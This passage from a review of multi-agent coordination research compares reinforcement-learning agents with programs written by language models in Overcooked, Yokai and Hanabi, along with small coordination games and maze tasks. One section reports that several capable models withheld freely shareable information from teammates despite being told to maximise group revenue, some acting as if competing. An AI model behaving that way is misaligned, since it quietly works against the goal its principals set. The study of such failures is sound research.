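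The change to the agents' observations described earlier raised other-play's score in a Demo Cook kitchen from 47 to about 117, still far below the programs' scores of more than 190. Better RL methods might therefore narrow the gap considerably without closing it.

### Scores in Yokai

In Yokai, players sort face-down cards into groups of one colour. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one, and reveals or places a hint. Players can end the game early for a higher score, but they lose points if the cards are not correctly grouped.

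In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) trained RL agents on this game for a billion steps each. With two players and nine cards, a team that never ends the game early can score at most 4. The main version keeps showing players the colours of cards they have already seen, even after the cards move. In the harder versions, players must remember the colours or play with 16 cards.

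| Method | 9 cards | 9 cards, from memory | 16 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play RL | 7.5 / 1.6 | not tested | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| High-entropy RL | 7.5 / 4.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Other-play | 6.6 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | not tested |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 / 2.8 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra programs | 7.5 / 7.3 | 6.3 / 6.5 | 8.2 / 8.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 programs | 7.0 / 7.0 | 7.1 / 6.9 | 8.4 / 8.0 |

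*Each cell gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score.*

The first column is the best test of coordination. Self-play RL agents learned the game as well as Astra's programs did. But when paired with unfamiliar partners, the RL agents lost most of their score, while Astra's programs lost almost none of theirs.

In the harder versions, the RL agents failed even with their training partners, so they had not learned the game. A program has an advantage unrelated to coordination, because it can store each colour in a list and use a standard search to check whether the cards are connected, while a network has to learn to do both from reward. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also had five people play 25 games of the nine-card version from memory. The players averaged 5.7, below the programs' scores, but the sample is too small for a reliable comparison.

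### Following written conventions in Hanabi

In Hanabi, programs that language models wrote from the rules alone did worse than the best RL agents, which score about 24 in both self-play and cross-play. Chirra and colleagues then gave the models a guide to the H-group Level 1 conventions, which many human players and the Will-Hanabi bot follow.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With human-trained bots | With Will-Hanabi |
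|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra programs, rules only | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| Astra programs, with guide | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Fable programs, rules only | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable programs, with guide | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid using Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid using Fable's programs | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

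With the guide, Fable's programs scored 20.25 when paired with Will-Hanabi, close to the 21.05 that two copies of the bot score together. In two-player games with Will-Hanabi, no RL agent scored above 6 without help from a program. The guide did not help Fable's programs play with the bots trained on human games, perhaps because the people in those games didn't all follow the guide's conventions.

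Under the conventions, a player normally discards the oldest card that nobody has given a hint about, so a hint about that card may mean "play this" or "don't discard this". One of Astra's programs tracks both meanings and drops one when later moves rule it out.

Some conventions also require players to work out why a teammate gave a hint. Suppose the red stack has reached 1 in a three-player game. The second player holds the red 2 without knowing it, and the third holds the red 3. The first player hints to the third about the red 3, although that card can't be played yet. From this, the second player can infer that they hold the red 2. They play it, and then the third plays the red 3. Astra's programs never completed this sequence, called a finesse, when they had only the rules. With the guide, they completed it in 32 per cent of the cases where it was possible, compared with 48 per cent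 for Will-Hanabi.

Weaker models had more trouble with the guide, which is useful only if the model can turn its conventions into working code. The guide lowered the self-play score of GPT-5.5's programs from 16.8 to 11.4, although their score with Will-Hanabi rose from about 7 to 10. The self-play score of GPT-5.6 Luna's programs fell from 13.8 to 1.5, and their score with Will-Hanabi was below 2 whether or not the model had the guide.

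### Combining programs with reinforcement learning

Chirra and colleagues suspect that programs do worse than RL agents in Hanabi because it's hard to write rules for updating beliefs about hidden cards over a long game. A recurrent network can learn to do this through self-play, but it can't read a guide to the conventions. Their hybrid method trains a network by self-play while encouraging it to imitate a program written with the guide. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

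$$L_{\text{self-play}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(\hat{a} \mid \tau)\right].$$

The first term is the usual self-play loss, which falls as the team's score improves. In the second, $\hat{a}$ is the move the program would make after the history $\tau$, and the average is over the network's own games. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.2. If the network gives the program's move a probability of 0.9, the weighted penalty is $0.2 \times 0.11$, or about 0.02. If the probability is 0.01, the weighted penalty is about 0.92. The network can still choose a different move if the gain in self-play is large enough.

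Many sets of conventions can earn a high score in Hanabi, so the reward does little to steer the network towards the ones people use. The program does this instead, while the reward still trains the network to play well, including in situations the program handles badly.

The hybrid agents scored about 24 with one another, almost as high as the best RL agents, and had the highest scores with both kinds of human-like bot. They did slightly better with Will-Hanabi than the bot does with itself. The hybrid uses the same algorithm as high-entropy training, with the imitation term added. High-entropy agents scored 11.64 with the human-trained bots and 4.41 with Will-Hanabi, while the hybrid agents, guided by Astra's program, scored 21.75 and 21.97. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce agents that fit human conventions if something in the training indicates which conventions to use.

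The hybrid agents' advantage over Astra's programs is smaller in larger teams. With Will-Hanabi, they were slightly ahead in three-player games, about level in four-player games, and behind in five-player games, where they scored about 20.0 to the programs' 20.9.

### How the programs cooperate

Chirra and colleagues could read the programs' code to look for the methods that make them good partners. The simplest method is to choose a role based on the map. In Demo Cook Simple, only the cook in the left-hand room can see the recipe, and only the cook in the right-hand room can reach the plates and the serving area. A program written by Claude Opus 5 checks which room it is in. If it is on the left, it starts the recipe, and if it is on the right, it checks which ingredient is in the pot and fetches more of it. Another model that reads the same description can arrive at this division of labour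 without prior agreement.

Programs also avoid relying too heavily on their partners. The right-hand cook starts cooking alone if its partner does nothing for a long time. In one of Astra's programs, a cook waits if its partner is carrying the last ingredient the pot needs, but stops waiting if the pot hasn't changed for six steps. In Hanabi, a program by Fable at first treats certain hints as signs that a card is safe to play. It relies on this interpretation less after one such play loses a life, and abandons it after two.

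The Test-Time kitchens are harder because the cooks have to agree on a signal while they play. One of Fable's programs compares 17 explanations of its partner's behaviour, including that the partner isn't sending any useful signal. Each explanation $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which the program updates as

$$w_k \leftarrow \frac{w_k\, \ell_k}{\sum_j w_j\, \ell_j},$$

where $\ell_k$ is large if the explanation predicted what happened and small if it did not. Suppose two explanations start with equal weights, and $\ell_k$ is 0.9 for a correct prediction and 0.1 for a wrong one (the numbers are invented). If one explanation is right twice and the other is wrong twice, their weights become about 0.99 and 0.01. The cook can then use the more likely explanation to choose the next dish.

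Some programs also adjust the signals they send. One written by Fable places markers on the counters to indicate the recipe. If the pot stays empty for 20 steps, or the cook starts with the wrong ingredient, the program tries a different arrangement of markers. One written by Astra records which ingredient the cook chose after each signal and reuses the signals that worked. When it plays the cook, it treats a change of signal during cooking as a correction.

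Chirra and colleagues see the high scores in the Test-Time kitchens as evidence that programs adapt to one another, but the scores alone don't establish this. Some programs start with a convention based on position, such as the left side for one recipe and the right side for the other. Independent programs that start with the same convention don't need to adapt to one another to agree on it.

Fable's log provides more direct evidence. In Test-Time Simple, the official feedback came only from self-play, but Fable wrote several partners with different codes and tested its program with them, in effect creating a small population of unfamiliar partners. Some could not read its signal, so Fable added the rule for switching codes. It then checked that partners moving at half speed didn't cause unnecessary switches. A partner that counted markers instead of looking at their positions remained incompatible.

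These examples show what individual programs can do. Chirra and colleagues did not measure how removing individual methods from the code affects the score, so the examples don't show how much each method adds.

### Revision and model capability

Revision makes a large difference, especially for weaker models. Chirra and colleagues compared three ways to produce a program. In the single-shot setting, the model receives all the information in one prompt and writes the program once. In the other two, the model uses the coding tool, and the researchers evaluate either the first version it submits or the final one.

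| Model | Single shot | First version with the coding tool | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −40 | −43 | 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 113 | 159 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 152 | 119 | 170 |

*Average cross-play scores over the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, calculated from the scores for each kitchen. A very low score in one Grounded Coordination kitchen accounts for most of each of Luna's negative averages.*

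Across the ten versions of the three games, the final program scored higher in cross-play than the first draft in all 30 comparisons, and higher than the single-shot program in 25. The first draft beat the single-shot program in only eight, so the coding tool helped mainly by letting models test and revise their programs.

Even without revision, Astra's programs beat the best RL cross-play score in nine of the ten game versions, falling short only in Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues conclude that their programs succeeded where earlier ones had failed because of both better models and revision. The instructions alone can't explain the difference, because Hayler and colleagues had already warned their models about incompatible conventions.

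Capability mattered most when the cooks had to agree on signals during the game. In Demo Cook Simple, Luna's programs scored 85 in cross-play and GPT-5.5's scored 125. In Test-Time Simple, they scored 8 and 33, while those of the four strongest models all scored at least 155.

More capable models are also better at creating private conventions when the goal is a high self-play score. In another experiment, Chirra and colleagues told models to maximise this score and selected the programs that scored highest on it. Stronger models reached higher self-play scores but had larger gaps between their self-play and cross-play scores. When the goal was to work with independent partners, the stronger models achieved better cross-play scores. Language models can thus produce the same kind of incompatibility as self-play RL agents when given the same goal.

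### Testing for memorised solutions

The models may have been trained on text about OvercookedV2, whose kitchens and results have been public since 2025. To check, Chirra and colleagues asked four models to name the six kitchens, explain how to coordinate in them, and draw their layouts. Another language model graded the answers.

Astra could not name any of the kitchens and got no points for explaining the coordination problems or drawing the layouts. It scored 10 per cent overall. Fable named all six and scored 66 per cent. None of the four models drew a layout exactly. Since Astra's programs did about as well as Fable's, success doesn't seem to require knowing facts about the benchmark. But a model that fails to recall something when asked directly may still recognise it when it reads the full description of the game.

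The models showed much more knowledge of Hanabi. They scored 83 to 89 per cent on questions about the H-group conventions, but only 42 to 75 per cent on applying the conventions to examples. This knowledge could explain why even programs written without the guide did better with Will-Hanabi than RL agents did. Chirra and colleagues did not run a similar test for Yokai.

They also designed two new kitchens, so the models could not have read any solutions for them. The table compares four models with RL agents trained by self-play.

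| Method | Block Grid | Pipeline Cook |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play RL | 90 / 31 | 80 / 36 |
| GPT-6 Sol programs | 51 / 45 | 64 / 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 programs | 67 / 69 | 77 / 73 |
| GPT-6 Astra programs | 74 / 66 | 81 / 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 programs | 76 / 64 | 80 / 75 |

*Each cell gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score.*

The RL agents did best with their training partners in Block Grid, but with unfamiliar partners the stronger models' programs scored at least twice as much as the RL agents in both kitchens. One of Astra's programs for Pipeline Cook subtracts the ingredients its partner is carrying from those it still needs to fetch. When the cooks block each other, the one with a finished dish usually has priority.

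These results make it unlikely that the models copied known solutions, but the models may still have drawn on general knowledge about Overcooked or on research on coordination. The new kitchens also follow the rules of an existing game, and the only RL agents tested there came from ordinary self-play, the method most likely to produce incompatible conventions.

The tests also don't rule out that the programs work together because the language models that wrote them were trained on similar text. Chirra and colleagues accept that shared knowledge may help, and point out that people also rely on it when they cooperate with strangers. Such knowledge would be less useful with a partner that doesn't share it. In OvercookedV2 and Yokai, the programs played only with other programs written by language models, and no people took part in any of the three games.

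### What carries over to a new game

The finished programs can be as narrow as an RL agent trained in one kitchen. Astra's program for the simpler Grounded Coordination kitchen contains the exact positions of the button, the pot, the ingredients and the serving area, so the cook would walk to the wrong places if the kitchen were mirrored. One of Astra's Hanabi programs works only with two players and an input of 658 numbers, so it would not fit a five-player game. Chirra and colleagues never ran a finished program in another layout or game, and they didn't ask the models to write programs that would work in several.

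The procedure carried over between games. The same models and coding tools produced good programs for OvercookedV2, Yokai and Hanabi once they had a description of the new game and a suitable template. RL algorithms can also be run again on each game, but the methods designed for unfamiliar partners did not transfer as well. Of the three methods that Ruhdorfer and colleagues compared in Hanabi, high-entropy training did best, but it did worse than other-play in two-player Yokai. In three-player Yokai, high-entropy agents learned to end the game on the first move. Other-play needed a new list of symmetries for Yokai. When it swapped only the colours, as in Hanabi, its cross-play score was 2.1. Adding rotations of the board raised the score to 4.8.

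The coding procedure therefore handles changes of game better than a new RL training run does. The final programs still depended on repeated trial runs in a simulator. Astra's single-shot programs are stronger evidence that a model can use a written description directly, because they had no trial runs before the test. But they were written from complete and accurate descriptions of small games, and a household robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would not have such a description.

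## Where language-model agents fail to cooperate

Language models can fail to cooperate even when they have a complete and accurate description of the game. Hayler and colleagues, from the same Oxford laboratory as Chirra and colleagues, tested models in nine games that can each be explained in a paragraph or two. Text agents using GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed to cooperate with copies of themselves in seven of the nine, although they had been told to play in a way that would suit unfamiliar partners.

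### Nine small games

A lost game of Hanabi can result from poor memory, poor planning or a misread hint, and it is hard to tell which. Hayler and colleagues therefore chose games that each isolate one problem. They count a game as a failure if the score is at or below a set threshold, which is zero in Cat & Dog.

| Game | What the partners have to do | Grok 4.1 Fast failures | GPT-5.2 failures |
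|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | Signal with a light, or pay to remove the wall | 53% | 9% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Play ten rounds of a similar game, seeing the answer after each | 4% | 16% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | The same, but the sender can't see which signal its button produces | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a hidden card when one code is better than the rest | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a hidden card when two codes are equally good | 21% | 20% |
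| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for two turns | 14% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends of a tunnel with one tile that holds only one player | 0% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | Choose a matching row and column from many equally good pairs | 34% | 22% |
| Permuted Levers | Pick the same lever, though each player sees different numbering | 2% | 2% |

*Each rate comes from 50 or 100 games between two copies of the same model.*

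Hayler and colleagues expect failure rates close to zero because the games are so simple. They are a little harsh on Grok in their count of seven, since its 4 per cent failure rate in Ad-Hoc Conventions amounts to two games in 50. Grok and GPT-5.2 also did well in that game on average, scoring 96 and 83 over the ten rounds, while a pair that always paid to reveal the answer would have scored 50. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, however, both models took risks and averaged slightly less than the 8 points they could have guaranteed by playing safe.

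### Two "natural" conventions

In one game of Cat & Dog, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini saw a cat. It noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but reasoned that "on" usually goes with the first option, which was the cat. It considered removing the wall for a guaranteed 5 points, but decided that two rational players would probably try for 10, so it turned on the light.

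GPT-5.2 reasoned that Alice had deliberately sent a signal, and that a light would naturally mean an active warning and therefore the dog. It guessed "dog" and the team lost 10 points. Its reasoning never included the option of ending the game for half a point, which would have been the better choice with an unknown partner.

Two self-play RL agents with opposite codes get the same outcome when they meet, but they reach it differently. An RL agent settles on its code over many practice games, and nothing in its training indicates that the code is arbitrary. Gemini recognised that its code was arbitrary but used it anyway. Because it consistently chose the same code, it coordinated well with copies of itself.

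Other models had no usable code. Hayler and colleagues tested each model 100 times in the same situation. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whether they saw a cat or a dog, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal Alice had seen. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the safe action in both roles.

More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 with low reasoning effort to 0.9 with high effort, because it more often assumed that a shared convention existed. Three newer models improved, but by very different amounts. Between low and high effort, the rate at which they removed the wall rose from 0 to 74 per cent for Claude Opus 5, from 26 to 49 per cent for Grok 4.5, and from 6 to 11 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

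### When the wording misleads

The earlier tests with coloured lights and a German translation showed that wording alone can change how language models play Cat & Dog. RL agents in these games never read a description, so wording can't mislead them.

The effect of wording is easier to trace in code agents, which explain their choice of code. Many tried to find an obvious convention by putting the options in order. In Cat & Dog they often matched the first animal with the first setting of the light, but they disagreed about which setting came first. Some listed "on" before "off", while others put "off" first by treating off and on as 0 and 1. Another weakness is that alphabetical order depends on the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

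In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Alice sends a square or a circle to tell Bob whether the correct lever is blue or red. Gemini 3 Pro's program sorted both pairs of words alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. Grok 4.1 Fast's program kept both pairs in the order the description listed them, so a square meant blue. Both programs came with the explanation that other models would probably make the same choice. In DeepSeek V3.2's program, a square meant "the same lever as last time".

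The table shows how much this hurt performance. Five models each wrote six programs for every game, and the researchers paired programs from the same model and from different models.

| Game | Safe score | Self-play | Cross-play, same model | Cross-play, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 5 | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 50 | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 8 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
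| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 8 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

*Averages over the five models. The safe score is what a pair can guarantee without a shared code.*

In the first three games, programs written by different models scored less together than they could have guaranteed by playing safe. Self-play RL agents have the same problem.

### When the wording helps

In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the labels on the cards and actions helped the programs coordinate. The first player holds card 1 or 2 and can signal which by choosing action A or C. The two possible codes are equally good, but almost all the programs used A for 1 and C for 2, which earned them 9.5 points. RL methods for zero-shot coordination can't use the order of the labels to pick a code, so they choose the safe option, which earns 8 points.

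The same habit of following alphabetical order lowers scores in the original Tiny Hanabi, where only the reverse code, A for 2 and C for 1, can score 10 every time. RL methods solve this version easily because it has a single best answer. Some language models found that code, but others used the alphabetical one, and their programs scored poorly together.

Hayler and colleagues built another game to test this conflict. Players have to choose the same lever. One lever pays slightly more than the others, at 1.01 points, while another is marked with a big red arrow. Either choice would work if everyone made it, but Gemini 3 Pro always chose the better-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its programs.

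Text agents used meaning more successfully in Hint-Guess, a game played by a hinter and a guesser. Each player holds cards marked with a number and a letter, and both can see all the cards. One of the guesser's cards is the target, but only the hinter knows which. The hinter picks a card from their own hand as a hint, and the guesser then tries to identify the target.

Suppose the guesser holds 1B and 2C, and the hinter holds 1B and 3A. If the target is 1B, the hinter can show its own 1B. If the target is 2C, the hinter has no similar card, so it shows 3A. The guesser can work out that the hinter would have shown 1B to mean 1B, so the target must be 2C. People often reason this way about unfamiliar words.

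Hayler and colleagues tested four models in four types of situation, with 48 games for each type. In three types, the hinters always chose the hint a person would choose, and in the hardest they did so 94 per cent of the time. The guessers were right in all of these games in the first three types and 92 per cent of them in the hardest. In games with other hands, a few failures occurred because the models overcomplicated the task. In one, the hinter showed 1B because the target was 1B. GPT-5.4 held that card but guessed 1A, because it had devised a more elaborate code in which 1B stood for something else.

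Code agents did poorly in Hint-Guess. They ignored similarities between the cards, sorted both hands and matched cards by position. They may have relied on this mechanical rule because a program has to work for every possible hand, whereas a text agent looks at one particular hand. Hayler and colleagues did not test this explanation.

In another game, code agents had an advantage over RL because they could reason about the game's description. Bob's lever releases either a tiger or a trampoline, and only Alice can see which. If she jumps, Bob can infer that it is a trampoline and pull the lever to catch her. Widely used RL algorithms usually learn that Alice should never jump and Bob should never pull, because neither gains by changing strategy alone. Several language models worked out the joint plan and wrote programs that followed it.

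### What short shared principles repair

Hayler and colleagues propose a language-model counterpart to other-play and off-belief learning: a short text that independent developers agree to include in their agents' prompts. They call this text a coordination-friendly definition.

The first version, written by hand, is an instruction to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The model checks whether a different signal would work just as well, or whether two interchangeable players could swap roles. In Cat & Dog, this test rules out using the light but allows removing the wall.

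With this written principle in their prompts, four models scored exactly 5 in every pairing in Cat & Dog. Examples of good play from three other games worked less well, and some pairs still had negative averages. Each pairing played only five games, but the contrast is clear.

The principle lowered Grok's failure rate in six of the nine games and GPT-5.2's in five, though some of the changes were small. It also made the agents too cautious. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Grok's average fell from 96 to 50 because the agents paid to reveal the answer in every round instead of learning a code. In Brittle Bridge, Grok's failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent as both players waited for the other to go first.

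Code agents benefited less. In Cat & Dog, the average score when programs written by different models played together rose from −0.5 to 4.5. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, it fell from 9.5 to 7.1, below the safe score, because the principle discouraged a convention that most of the programs shared. An arbitrary convention is a problem only if partners choose different ones, and the model can't infer whether they will from the rules alone.

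Hayler and colleagues also had language models search for a better principle:

1. GPT-5.4 proposes a change to the current text by adding, removing or rewording a point.
2. A second model checks programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast against the new text and revises any that break it.
3. The revised programs play one another, and the search keeps the new text if they cooperate better.

The search used only Cat & Dog and Brittle Bridge. It produced a one-sentence instruction to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. This instruction worked better than the hand-written version when Grok acted as a text agent, and it slightly improved cooperation between programs written by different models.

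Neither version helped text agents in a small form of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life, and they scored well below the 7.7 out of 9 that RL agents reach with high-entropy training. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro pointed out its partner's 1s because the red 1 was playable, but the hint also covered a yellow 1 that was no longer needed. GPT-5.2 assumed that every hinted card was useful, played the yellow 1 and lost the game.

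### Why the later programs did better

These results seem to contradict the success of the programs Chirra and colleagues tested. Their study used newer models and different games, and allowed programs to be revised using test runs. In their experiments, newer models and revision both helped, though only within the games they chose.

Even GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote incompatible programs at first. In the Test-Time Wide kitchen, its first submitted versions averaged 176 in self-play but only 36 in cross-play. The cross-play average rose to 177 after revision.

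The two studies have no game in common, so nobody has measured how much the choice of game matters. Chirra and colleagues did not run their coding agents on the nine small games or test the older models that had failed there. Astra might therefore still fail in some of the small games, or GPT-5.2 might have done reasonably well in the kitchens.

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both studies, and its results suggest that the game matters. As a text agent in Cat & Dog, it accepted a penalty to remove the wall at most 11 per cent of the time. But the programs it wrote in a single attempt for the simpler Grounded Coordination kitchen averaged 130 in both self-play and cross-play. The equal scores suggest that the programs used the recipe button, that kitchen's equivalent of removing the wall, instead of a private code.

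One reason may be that a private code is less tempting in the kitchen. Let $q$ be the probability that the partner reads a signal correctly. In Cat & Dog, signalling beats removing the wall on average if

$$10q - 10(1-q) > 5,$$

which requires $q$ to be above 0.75. In the kitchen, a correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so paying 5 points to press the button leaves a net gain of 15. Ignoring the time each option takes, signalling is better only if

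$$20q - 20(1-q) > 15,$$

which requires $q$ to be above 0.875. A model that is 80 per cent sure of its code should therefore signal in Cat & Dog but press the button in the kitchen. The kitchen also lets cooks recover from a mistake, whereas Cat & Dog ends after one guess.

This explanation is tentative because Sol chose each move itself in one study and wrote programs in the other. Running current coding agents on the nine games, with and without revision, would separate the possible causes.

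### Good alone, worse in pairs

The maze experiments by Davidson and colleagues show that language models are often poor at settling on a convention before they act, even when they can talk to their partners. The mazes were six-by-six grids in which about 30 per cent of the cells were walls, and the shortest route usually took seven to nine steps. Each pair had up to 50 turns of conversation to combine its two half-maps and agree on a route.

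The researchers did not tell the agents how to describe positions or moves. A separate model read each conversation and extracted the agreed route. Software then checked the route under many possible coordinate systems, so a pair didn't lose points for using an unusual one. If the shortest route has $a$ steps and the agents finish $b$ steps from the goal, their score is

$$\frac{a-b}{a}.$$

A pair that starts eight steps away and gets within two steps of the goal scores 0.75.

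About half of the 32 models solved the mazes almost perfectly when working alone with a complete map. Splitting the information across two maps significantly lowered the scores of about a third of the models. Scores dropped further when models worked in pairs, especially for small models trained to imitate larger ones. GPT-5-nano, for example, did far worse than GPT-5.

When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first but only 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. When GPT-4.1-mini started, o3 defined its terms less carefully than in its own opening messages. It partly copied its partner's vaguer style and planned only a step or two ahead.

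Davidson and colleagues tested the effect of the opening by letting o3 begin the conversation and then replacing it with a copy of its weaker partner. A single message from o3 substantially raised the weaker models' scores. The message couldn't have contained the solution, because o3 had seen only half of the map. When two weak models began instead, bringing in o3 helped less the longer they had talked.

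Whether to give the row or the column first is an arbitrary convention, like the meaning of the light in Cat & Dog. RL agents in Cat & Dog have no way to discuss their code, but the models in the maze could have agreed on an order in one sentence. They therefore failed partly because they did not identify the need to agree.

Davidson and colleagues expect similar problems among coding agents that can each see only some of a project's files. These agents would need to agree on folder structure, software versions and shared code, much as the maze agents need to agree on coordinates. The researchers did not test this, but they cite Pan and colleagues (2025), who found that poor communication and conflicting behaviour were important causes of failure when teams of agents worked on mathematics and coding tasks.

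### Not helping when help is free

A model may also understand what its partner needs and still not provide it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested eight language models in a turn-based game where agents could share information without penalty. Their instructions were to maximise the group's revenue, so they had nothing to gain by refusing to help.

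OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent of the best possible group performance, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent with the same instructions. Across the eight models, general capability did not predict how well a group did.

A low score could mean that agents did not help each other or that they could not use the help they received. To separate these causes, the researchers automated one side of the communication. For example, if a group scores much higher when software shares the information, the agents' failure to share it was probably lowering the group's score. The researchers found that several capable models withheld information, and some behaved as if they were bargaining or competing.

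The two problems needed different remedies. Explicit instructions on how to communicate roughly doubled the performance of models that had struggled to carry out the task. A small reward for sharing helped models that had withheld information.

The low score for o3 is surprising because o3 was one of the better partners in the maze, possibly because neither agent there can move without the other's agreement, so ignoring a partner stops the task. An agent that can carry on with its own work has less need to respond. This suggests that a model's willingness to share depends on the situation as well as on its ability to communicate.

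This failure also differs from the usual one in RL agents, which may never discover that a message is useful when trained on a shared reward. Once they do, training reinforces sending it. A language model gets the shared goal only as an instruction, and may still follow habits from earlier training that suit negotiation better than teamwork.

### When interests differ

In mixed-motive situations, agents can gain by working together but don't want exactly the same outcome, so they can have good reasons to withhold help. The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested how well language-model agents found and used opportunities for mutual gain in such situations. The agents interacted through text with varied partners, in scenarios that ranged from negotiations to problems in which a group does well only if enough members contribute.

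*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports that the agents fell well short of cooperating reliably, especially when they had to persuade others or get them to follow a norm. Overcooked and Hanabi hardly test these skills, because all players receive the same reward and nobody has to be persuaded to pursue it. A model that writes excellent programs for those games may therefore still negotiate poorly. The contest used models from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

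## Is reinforcement learning the cause, or the lack of pretraining?

A language-model agent and an RL agent in the same kitchen usually differ in pretraining, network size, input and available actions, as well as in whether they were trained on the game. If the language-model agent does better in a new kitchen, any of these differences could be the reason.

Developers also train most current language models partly by reinforcement learning, and the models trained to reason at length did best in the Hanabi tests by Ramesh and colleagues. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make a model narrow, though it could still do so when agents practise one cooperative game together.

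### Comparisons that would separate the causes

A fair test would change one thing at a time, then measure how well the agents do with new partners, layouts or games.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of pretraining | Start from random or pretrained weights | Network, input and reinforcement learning |
| Input format | Describe the situation in numbers or in text | Network size, pretraining and amount of practice |
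| Model size | Use a small or a large network | Pretraining data, input and practice |
| Narrow practice | Train with one partner and layout or with many | Network, algorithm and number of steps |
| Reinforcement learning | Train on rewards or on an expert's moves | Starting weights, input and games |

If reinforcement learning itself makes agents narrow, a pretrained model should lose its generality when trained by reinforcement learning, even on varied tasks. If the lack of pretraining is the cause, an agent trained from scratch should stay narrow even when its training tasks are varied. If the cause is too narrow a range of training tasks, both pretrained agents and those trained from scratch should generalise after training on varied tasks, and neither should after training on a narrow range.

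The XLand agents learned to handle new games and rules without pretraining, which suggests that the lack of pretraining is not the only cause of poor generalisation. Few studies have tested pretraining directly, and the test with R3D2, a Hanabi agent that takes text input, measured only how quickly the agent learned.

### A pursuit game with equal observations

*Zero-Shot Utility and Efficient Adaptation in Vision-Language Multi-Agent Control*, presented at ICML in 2026, compares RL agents with vision-language models, which process images as well as text, in a cooperative pursuit game. Both kinds of agent have the same limited view of their surroundings, which removes one of the usual differences between them. The RL agents learn with independent PPO or with MAPPO, a version of PPO that uses information from the whole team during training.

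The vision-language models played usefully without any training on the game, while RL agents at the start of their training could do almost nothing. This is an advantage for anyone who needs an agent immediately. But the comparison is between a pretrained network and a nearly random one, so it gives little evidence about how well fully trained agents generalise.

The researchers then trained the vision-language models on 1,000 to 25,000 expert demonstrations using LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. The adapted models soon became competitive with the RL agents, even over long games.

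The game varied in five ways: the appearance of things, their meaning, the layout of the observations, the number of agents and the size of the environment. The adapted models were especially robust to changes in appearance and meaning. Fully trained RL agents still performed best in the original game and in some variants that required a lot of coordination.

Plausibly, pretraining helps a model recognise what it is looking at, while long practice in the game teaches agents to coordinate. However, the adapted models learned from an expert's moves and the RL agents from rewards, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. Researchers could check this by training a small network from scratch on the same demonstrations, or by training the vision-language model on rewards. The demonstrations also require an expert at the game, and a new task may not have one. None of the five variations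 replaced the teammates with unfamiliar ones, so the results mainly concern changes to the environment.

### Training a team of language models

Adding multi-agent reinforcement learning to a pretrained model is another way to separate the causes. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) treats a team of language models as a Dec-POMDP. Each model's prompt is its observation, its complete response is its action, and the team receives one shared reward.

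The reinforcement learning described earlier needs a prediction of the reward to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. For language models, this usually means training another large network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids the extra network by having a model answer the same prompt several times and comparing each answer with the average. Liu, Chen and colleagues extend this to teams in a method called MAGRPO:

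1. Give each model its own prompt for the same task.
2. Have each model write $G$ responses.
3. Combine the models' responses into $G$ joint answers, using one response from each model, and score every joint answer.
4. Compare each score with the average for the group.

If the joint answer $g$ earns a return of $R^{(g)}$, its advantage is

$$A^{(g)} = R^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R^{(k)}.$$

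Suppose four joint answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so their advantages are 0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. Training makes each model more likely to repeat its contribution to the best answer and less likely to repeat its contribution to the worst. In a task with several turns, the return at each turn includes only the rewards from that turn onwards.

All the models receive the same advantage. If one writes a good helper function and another uses it wrongly, training discourages both responses. The method relies on many comparisons to identify which contributions tend to help. Once training ends, each model needs only its own prompts and history.

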